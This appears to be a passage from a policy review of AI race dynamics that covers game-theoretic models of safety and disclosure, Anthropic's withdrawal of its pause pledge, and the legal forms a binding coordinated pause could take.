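Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. In the second, teams do not know even their own capability, and both choose µ/(2e), again up to 1. This may sound odd, but in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues considered it close to reality, because research groups knew what resources they had and did not know how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

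| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but no frontier developer can return to it. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and neither is safer in every row. When µ is large, secrecy is safer because only weak teams take risks if they cannot see each other, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If they can see each other, two strong teams that are close in capability will also take risks.

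Openness is safer when enmity and µ are both low. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only two thirds if it cannot see its rival's progress, but it takes every precaution if it can see that it is at least 0.5 ahead.

Openness is more dangerous with more competitors, because the top two teams are then usually closer in capability. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, five teams that know every team's capability face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 42 per cent for two teams.

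The model gives a reason to be wary of publishing rankings of teams' progress, but it has little bearing on other kinds of disclosure. Each team in it chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others then do, so two teams that discover they are equally far along cannot agree to be careful and check on each other.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, add luck. In their two-team model, a team whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the race's decisiveness and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. A score advantage of 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. When m is zero,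 both teams have an equal chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues'.

Decisiveness, measured by m, matters most to teams that know they are level. Their best safety level is 2 divided by the product of m and the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, that is 0.4 when m is 5 and 0.1 when m is 20, and it approaches zero as the race becomes perfectly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by less, so evenly matched teams keep some precautions.

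Emery and colleagues find that openness makes teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close. As decisiveness falls, teams that can see a wide gap quickly become more careful, and only close rivals keep taking large risks. Teams that cannot see each other are slower to add precautions because they never learn that the race is effectively over. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, openness was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Complete ignorance remained at least as safe as either.

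The figure of 6 should not be applied to real companies. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk at those values of enmity and µ is about 49.5 per cent whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams', so the simulations start where the two conditions carry almost equal risk. Nobody has measured m for AI development. Emery and colleagues suggest that m would be high if progress came mainly from running known algorithms on more computing power, and low if progress depended on undiscovered ideas. They would favour hiding performance in the first case and sharing it in the second.

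Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which fits an industry where several companies deploy powerful models at once. Each team then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer itself. The loser, which is more likely to be a weak team that has cut corners, also adds to the danger. Over the range they consider realistic, the risk rises with the loser's share of responsibility for safety, however much the teams know about each other.

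Teams in this model still choose only once. Emery and colleagues note that information could play a different role in a longer contest, where each side can respond to what the other has done.

### Watching a rival over time

Fudenberg and Koh study such a contest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model of racing and pacing described earlier. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at speed g. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

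Hazard is low below (1 − g)(α − β), high above (1 − g)α, and intermediate between the two. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. The table assumes that hazard is constant above the safety level and that all firms start at that level. Its example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard | In the example | Rivals see progress at once | Rivals see it after a lag L |
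|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not | Pacing fails however short the lag |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Pacing holds up to a longest lag, L* |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not | Pacing holds at any lag |

The last column describes the detection lag. A firm's new model becomes visible only when deployed, and until then it earns nothing and endangers nobody. In the middle region, each firm keeps pace with safety as long as everything it has seen suggests that its rival is doing the same. If it sees anything else, it races from then on.

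A firm that cheats can therefore race for a period L before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both are now at full speed. With discount rate r and constant hazard h, cheating is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + h)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + h)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, when the cheat's lasting lead scales up profits. Keeping the pace forever is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest lag at which pacing holds is L*, where B(L*) = P(0).

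With a discount rate of 3, pacing in the example is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. Solving the integrals gives B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)]e^(−(1.5 + h)L), and cheating pays whenever this exceeds 0.4:

| Lag | Value of cheating at hazard 0.7 | Value of cheating at hazard 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.360 |
| 0.3 | 0.411 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.395 |
| 0.7 | 0.436 | 0.403 |

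Pacing holds for lags of up to about 0.20 at the lower hazard and about 0.61 at the higher one. A longer lag is tolerable when the hazard is higher because a firm that races ahead is more likely to destroy its own profits.

One unit of time is how long a firm working at full speed takes to raise its capability by 1, which in the example multiplies its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. If the unit were a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks, but a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms value a dollar of next year's profit at only five cents. If the unit were ten years, the discount rate would be a more ordinary 30 per cent a year and the lag would be two years. The example shows how the lag and the hazard interact, but it can't be used to decide how often a regulator should inspect.

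Racing is also an equilibrium at both hazards, however short the lag. Each firm then gets 0.370 or 0.345, depending on the hazard, instead of the 0.4 it would get if both paced. But a firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to race regardless would lose profit by slowing down alone, and nobody would be safer, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm.

Even a firm that is slightly ahead may be unable to start the cooperation. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, such a firm gets 0.3448 if it races from the start, but only 0.3396 if it keeps to the safe pace until its rival catches up and then races. Seeing each other's progress therefore makes it possible for firms to keep to the safe pace but doesn't ensure that they will. They still need some reason to expect restraint from each other, and exchanging promises, as in the two-way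 messages in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, might give them one.

The threat that sustains pacing, to race for good after a breach, is also crude. Firms in the model never misread what they see, but a real company might mistake a rival's efficient new training method for a breach of the agreed pace. If it then carried out the threat, one false alarm would end the cooperation.

### When stopping is permanent

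Visibility helps more in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms each advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from advancing, so it disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger of advancing outweighs the growth in its own profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

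If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime while the danger continues. Suppose α, β and the discount rate are as before, and the hazard is 2.5 whenever either firm is advancing. Each firm then gets 0.222 if both race forever and 0.333 if both stop immediately. A firm that stops first gets 0.263 if the average delay is 0.1, but only 0.196 if it is 0.5. If the average delay is longer than the break-even value of 0.25, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

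With a shorter delay, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Visibility has a stronger effect here than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, largely because a stop is irreversible in this model. A company that sees its rival stop therefore knows what the rival will do from then on, whereas seeing a pause would only show what it is doing today. Real companies have no such commitment, since they can restart training whenever they like.

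Faster detection can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. Each firm then prefers that the other stop first, and it loses little by waiting if it would quickly learn that the other had stopped. When trust is moderate, an improvement in detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only a further improvement restores it.

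### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery and colleagues, model how a team will behave once it knows its position. In these models, information can only change how hard the team competes, because the team has no later chance to reward a rival's restraint or punish its absence. Fudenberg and Koh model how a team will behave if its rival can see what it does and respond. There, the reason to show restraint is that the rival can later reward it or punish its absence.

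The same news can therefore have opposite effects. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams take the greatest risks when they learn they are level, and a wide gap makes the leader safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a tie on the safety level is the natural starting point for pacing, and a wide gap is an obstacle because the leader has to wait while the follower catches up at full speed. The further behind the follower is, the less attractive waiting becomes.

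Real developers revise their plans every few months in response to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. But a company that expects the next model to give someone a permanent advantage may treat that release as the last move, and then a published ranking would have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues fear.

### What people did when they could see the score

Experiments could help settle which reaction is stronger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Pairs of participants played rival companies for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more in every round. The player with the most steps won a prize worth about £2.

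Winners who had made unsafe choices could then lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was their group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in the other two.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

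The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis after those null results. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 26 per cent lower for each extra step a player was ahead. This result was only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the model. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the odds were about 19 per cent higher for each extra step ahead. In simpler models that assumed position had the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, though not reliably.

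The game's rules could also explain any effect of falling behind. Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings, so someone who was probably going to lose anyway had less to lose from unsafe choices. A company that is behind in AI development has no such protection if the disaster it risks would harm everyone.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. Participants' odds of choosing the unsafe option were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. At 2.4 times the odds, a 50 per cent chance of choosing the unsafe option becomes about 70 per cent. These are associations, and the researchers warn against treating them as the effect of one move on the next.

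The experiment offers only limited evidence about the effect of publishing relative positions. Every participant could always see both players' progress, choices and accumulated risk, so it cannot show whether hiding positions would have led to safer choices. It does suggest that people respond more consistently to how a rival behaves than to how far ahead the rival is. If so, seeing a rival's choices may encourage either caution or recklessness, depending on what the rival does.

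A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models as agents in the same game. The models differed in how they responded to their position in the race, and a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the game. Such agents are a poor substitute for the missing human comparison.

### Publishing a ranking or certifying a limit

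A developer can reveal how far ahead it is, for example by publishing benchmark scores for its unreleased models. It can instead reveal that it has kept to a limit. An independent assessor could certify that none of its models, including those used only by its staff, exceeds an agreed level of capability.

When two firms are level, the strategy that sustains pacing requires only the certificate, because each firm needs to know whether its rival has gone faster than agreed but not the rival's exact score. In the models where openness is dangerous, the harm comes from revealing the size of the gap between developers, and a certificate hides most of that information. A developer just below the limit and one far below it receive the same certificate, so neither learns whether it is ahead or behind.

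Some information about positions would still leak. If the limit is tight enough to hold everyone back, developers will guess that their rivals are close to it too. A tie at the limit is less dangerous than an ordinary tie, because nobody can turn a small advantage into a large one without breaking the limit and losing the certificate.

A certificate is less useful when developers start far apart. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower may race until it catches up, so the leader needs to know how far the follower has progressed. The leader could ask an assessor to report only when the follower reaches the agreed level. But the leader would still have to accept losing its lead, and a certificate doesn't compensate for that.

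The timing of disclosure matters as much as its content. If an assessor inspects every three months and takes another month to report, a developer that breaks the limit just after an inspection can go undetected for four months. If the assessor doesn't examine internal models, the lag will last until deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators for this, because their continuing access could shorten or remove the lag.

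Publishing research findings would go further than a certificate or a ranking, because in Gan's model it removes the head start. A certificate keeps each company's methods private, which should make companies more willing to accept it, but it does not change the rewards of racing. If the hazard in the worked example is below 0.5, even an instant and perfectly accurate certificate cannot sustain pacing, because each company earns more when both race than when both hold back.

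## Why do firms hesitate to commit in advance to costly responses?

A developer that wants its rivals to expect restraint could promise to take a step such as pausing training if certain conditions are met. Mengesha offers a theoretical explanation of why firms avoid such promises but does not measure the costs. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which published a pledge to pause in 2023, withdrew it in February 2026 and explained why.

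### What a promise to pause costs

Firms bear some of the expense even if nothing goes wrong. A trigger is useful only if staff keep collecting and analysing the data behind it, and Mengesha warns that underfunded monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard, which protects models from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. These employees do useful work every day, so the figure indicates the staffing needed to be prepared rather than the amount of idle capacity.

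Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many departments had to cooperate to stop users from tricking the models into giving weapons advice. They built filters into products, dealt with customers whom the filters wrongly blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions and made sure partner companies ran the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

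Estimates of how much revenue and market position a firm would lose by pausing rest on argument and models. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could plausibly protect its models from state-backed attackers within about two years only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting deployment so tightly that the effect would be similar. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Gan's figure for the value of a one-month lead depends on his model's assumptions.

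Firms find such losses harder to accept when the alarm may be false. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky reports, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced its new policy. Its models passed most of the quick capability tests, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company could accept extra safeguards under that uncertainty, but a pause until the evidence became clear would have lasted at least nine months.

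A company that commits in advance also gives up the chance to decide later, when it knows more. Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment helps a company avoid the wrong choice if it predicted the future well, but otherwise makes the right choice harder. He thinks Anthropic's security standard led it to concentrate on a few measures against model theft, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, and perhaps to neglect routine security. Staff who consider a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

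Contracts for computing power add to the cost of a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. If payments continue during a pause, the company must make them from what it still earns. It may lose little if it pauses only training, because it can use the computers to serve customers, but withdrawing its models from sale would cut off the income that pays for the computers.

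Rosenbacke and colleagues add that investors have bet on speed and will not let companies slow down, and that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. They give no example of investors blocking a pause. American courts usually leave commercial judgements to directors, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors probably have more power because they can refuse the next round of funding, which a company with large computing bills may badly need.

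Finally, a published trigger could become evidence in a lawsuit. If a company crossed its own threshold and carried on, and someone was hurt, a claimant could argue that the company had known of the danger and ignored its own rule. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct legal risk in California, where the state law SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it.

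Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves such legal duties to separate documents, which keeps the company's voluntary promises apart from its enforceable ones. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason for its caution, because the policy also commits the company to acknowledging publicly when its models pose significant risks, and a claimant could use those admissions too.

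### An example with three firms

Suppose three firms face a common danger. A pause costs a firm 10 if it pauses alone and 2 if its rivals pause too, since a joint pause leaves their relative positions unchanged. A justified pause averts a loss of 24 that the three firms would have shared equally, so each benefits by 8. A pause after a false alarm averts nothing. If a share q of triggers is justified, a firm's expected benefit from pausing at every trigger is 8q.

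| Share of triggers that are justified | Expected benefit to the firm | Net result of pausing alone | Net result of a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 1.6 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| One in four | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| Half | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| All | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The firm accepts a joint pause if half of all triggers are justified, but refuses if only one in five is. It refuses to pause alone in both cases. Better tests can therefore make a joint pause acceptable, but not a pause alone, because even a certain benefit of 8 is less than the 10 the firm would lose by pausing alone. Even a firm that trusts its rivals completely will refuse a joint pause if it expects too many false alarms.

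A pause by one firm may benefit the three firms together even when no firm would choose to pause alone. When half the triggers are justified, the pause prevents combined losses of 12 on average, while the firm that pauses loses 10. The other two would gain by compensating it for pausing.

Discretion is also valuable in the example. Suppose the firms could find out after each trigger whether it was justified, and paused together only if it was. If half the triggers were justified, each firm would gain 6 half the time, or 3 on average, compared with 2 from pausing every time. If one in five were justified, it would gain 1.2 on average instead of losing 0.4. Waiting is better in both cases as long as the evidence arrives before the harm, but Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests it may not.

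Standby costs can also deter a firm from committing. If a trigger occurs once every ten years on average and half of triggers are justified, a promise to join a joint pause is worth 0.2 a year to each firm. A firm that has to spend more than that on readiness will prefer not to promise.

This assumes that one firm can avert the whole loss by pausing alone, which might be true if only its model were dangerous. If all three firms' models are dangerous, a firm that pauses alone loses 10 and may avert nothing.

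### Clauses that depend on rivals

A firm that would pause only if its rivals did too can write that condition into its commitment. In 2023 METR, which worked with Karnofsky on safety frameworks, suggested wording for such a clause, which Karnofsky reproduces. Under this clause, if other developers' work created unacceptable risks, a firm could continue its own only after exhausting other ways to prevent those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

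*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) shows how Anthropic's own clause became broader. Under the 2023 policy, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic "might" lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's wording required this lobbying after the company lowered its safeguards, whereas METR's required a developer to lobby first.

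Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. It first had to confirm this rigorously and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind stated more loosely in its own 2025 framework that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

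Of the three companies' versions, OpenAI's is the strictest because it limits how far the company can lower its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version sets no such limit and does not specify what a rival would have to do before the company could depart from its protocols.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

In the introduction to version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The detailed rule was narrower. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard,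 and it promised to rehearse such a pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that all developers of sufficiently dangerous models make a strong argument that their models will not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

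Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work and grades its own progress, but describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to continue. If that decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of the policy.

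Anthropic must have outside reviewers examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the company has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request other reviews and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's public log of changes (2026). Anthropic's governance commitments no longer include rehearsals of a pause. Competition does not easily explain why the company dropped them, because a rehearsal does not slow development and would make a later pause easier to carry out.

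Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. As an example of the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the report's own strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

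The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find its models dangerous. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic recorded in its log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required stronger documentation but not necessarily a pause. A company that runs its own tests has a stronger reason to settle such doubts in its own favour when the result could force it to pause.

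Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure that others would do the same, but he thinks this assurance is implausible. He also thinks most people would see pausing alone, without clear evidence of danger, as crying wolf. He does not rule out such a pause, since it might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want the company bound to it in advance.

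### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Another commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others objected that the promise to pause was the core of the policy and that people had relied on it when choosing jobs. One pointed to the financial interests of Amodei and Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president.

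Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had stated there that it might lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. He conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of decisions people had based on such promises. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the episode as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

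Williams and Freund initially viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, while a report that admits unacceptable danger and still justifies a release will not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises without the additional reporting. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather the company openly drop a promise than keep one it would not follow. They wish it had at least committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals or to board approval before it deploys very capable models.

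The rival clause only partly supports Karnofsky. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards after a particular event, but Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy. Even a careful reader of the clause could have wrongly concluded that the pledge would hold until a rival behaved recklessly.

### Conditional commitment or exit?

Version 3.0 has its own commitments about competitors, in an appendix that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make that argument, it will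 wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that costs it no more than it costs the competitor, but it does not promise to delay development to do so.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where even one competitor has weak safeguards, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Its position matches that of the firm in the example, which accepts a joint pause at a cost of 2 but refuses to pause alone at a cost of 10.

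The change also reversed the starting point. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and lower them if others did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopts the old clause, all of them can remain careful, because each keeps its safeguards until someone else drops them. But if they all adopt the new one, evenly matched developers can each wait for the others to go first, and none ever has to strengthen its safeguards.

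Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every developer three questions: who can stop training, what triggers that decision, and whether the decision would hold if competitors continued. A developer can honestly answer "no" to the last question. In the example where half the triggers are justified, a sincere firm gains 2 from a joint pause and wants to leave only if its rivals do, whereas a firm looking for an exit wants to be able to leave while its rivals are still pausing. A clause is therefore a genuine condition if it releases the firm only when a rival has failed to do its part.

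By that standard, Anthropic's old clause was too loose, because it applied when the company itself judged that a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold. The new appendix also relies on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, which the company admits will often involve guesswork. A stricter clause would name an event, such as a rival's deployment of a model above a stated threshold without a stated safeguard, and require an outside assessor to confirm it. The company could then relax only the safeguard that its rival lacked, and would have to restore it once the rival complied.

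Developers could object that a clause requiring proof would disadvantage an honest company during the detection lag. Embedded evaluators at every developer could reduce this problem, so this kind of commitment depends on rivals' disclosure as well as careful drafting.

The power to amend needs a limit too, or a company can avoid even a strict clause by deleting it. Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to announce any weakening 90 days ahead, and could not change its response to a trigger that had already occurred, rivals would have time to adjust before the promise lapsed. The company could still correct mistakes in its policy, though more slowly. But the rule would be voluntary, so the company could repeal even the notice period unless an outside party had the power to enforce it.

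## What forms could a binding commitment take, and would competition law allow them?

An outside party can enforce a developer's commitment through a contract, a deposit, a statute or the laws against deceiving the public. Several of these require an agreement between rivals, which raises a legal problem because competition law (antitrust law in the US) is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less.

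### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme under which developers would stop work together. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop developing or deploying similar models, and withhold related research. The other developers would hear of the failure and also pause work on similar models. They would all resume only after an investigation and new safeguards, and only if they met stated safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) summarises the scheme and examines whether it would be legal.

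Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. In voluntary pausing, developers have promised nothing and face only public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other that requires each to hire an outside tester, tell the others about failures, and pause. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests everyone's models and tells all its clients to pause when any client's model fails. Under pausing requirements, a law or regulation imposes the duty.

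If a company broke a pausing agreement by continuing to train, the other signatories could sue it. Courts usually award claimants what the breach cost them, and rivals would struggle to prove how much they had lost. Harm to the public would not count, because the public is not a party to the contract. The signatories could instead agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a punishment. To deter a breach, the sum has to match what the offender gains, which may be far more than its rivals can show they lost. A court could also order the developer to stop, but the training run might be over by then. An arbitrator named in the contract could act faster.

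An auditor would have no lost sales to claim damages for if a client broke its commitment, so their contract would have to specify the remedy. The auditor would also have to be willing to use that remedy against a client that pays its fees.

### An outsider with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a "supervisor", a team that works inside a developer but is independent of it and can halt any action on a short, published list. The list could include starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised would have an employee's access but could not halt anything.

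A concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Participating developers would pay into a common fund that the independent body administered, so that no developer paid its own supervisor. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

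None of this needs a new law to begin, because a developer could add the power to the contract that gives evaluators access. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to New York's bank clearing house, which supervised its members by agreement before the United States had a central bank. It examined banks when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But expulsion hurt banks because they needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. A developer that left a safety body would lose little unless cloud providers, insurers or government customers insisted on membership.

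Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that such a contract can easily become ineffective. Exceptions may grow until they cover everything important, or the company may write the list of triggers so that none ever applies. A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. For example, the Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

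A supervisor who can stop only one company also puts that company at a disadvantage, because its competitors can continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this, so for now they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers and how long it takes to check a model compared with building it. Under their proposal, contracts would follow, and then legislation.

### Pledges that wait for rivals

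A company that fears being the only one to hold back could sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough rivals have signed. The signatories would enforce it like any other contract. The difficulty is deciding how many rivals must sign before it takes effect.

Suppose there are five developers, and each one that holds back loses 6 but produces a safety benefit of 2 for every developer, including itself. Nobody holds back alone, because the result would be 2 − 6 = −4. If n developers sign a pledge to hold back, each signatory gets 2n − 6 and each outsider gets 2n. If the pledge takes effect with four signatures and the fifth developer stays out, each signatory gets 2 and the outsider gets 8, so every developer would prefer to be the outsider. If the pledge requires all five signatures, each developer gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing, so none gains by staying out. But a single developer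 that doesn't believe in the danger can then block the whole arrangement.

Models of sanctioned pledges suggest that penalizing signatories who cheat can make such a pledge hold. Here the penalty would have to exceed 4, because a signatory that cheats saves its cost of 6 but loses 2 in safety.

### Deposits that a company can lose

A developer could instead deposit money with a bank or a public body and forfeit it by breaking its promise, as the forfeitable bonds in Mengesha's registry would require. The holder already has the money and pays it out when an assessor certifies a breach, so nobody has to prove a loss or wait for a lawsuit. The recipient should have no stake in the race, because rivals who stood to receive the money would have a reason to allege breaches.

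A deposit has to be large to deter anyone. Gan's formulas implied a fine of about 27 billion dollars for a one-month lead by a company worth a trillion. A deposit of that size would earn interest, so the company would give up only the difference between that interest and what it could earn by investing the money itself. If those returns were 4 and 10 per cent a year, the difference would be about 1.6 billion dollars a year, which is a lot for a company that needs cash for computing power.

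### When a company breaks a public promise

A promise made outside a contract can still have legal force if it misleads people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which Felstead quotes, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has used this ban against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had deceived its users in this way. Facebook settled by accepting a 20-year order that, unlike the original promises, carried penalties if broken. In 2019 it agreed to pay 5 billion dollars over charges that it had violated the order.

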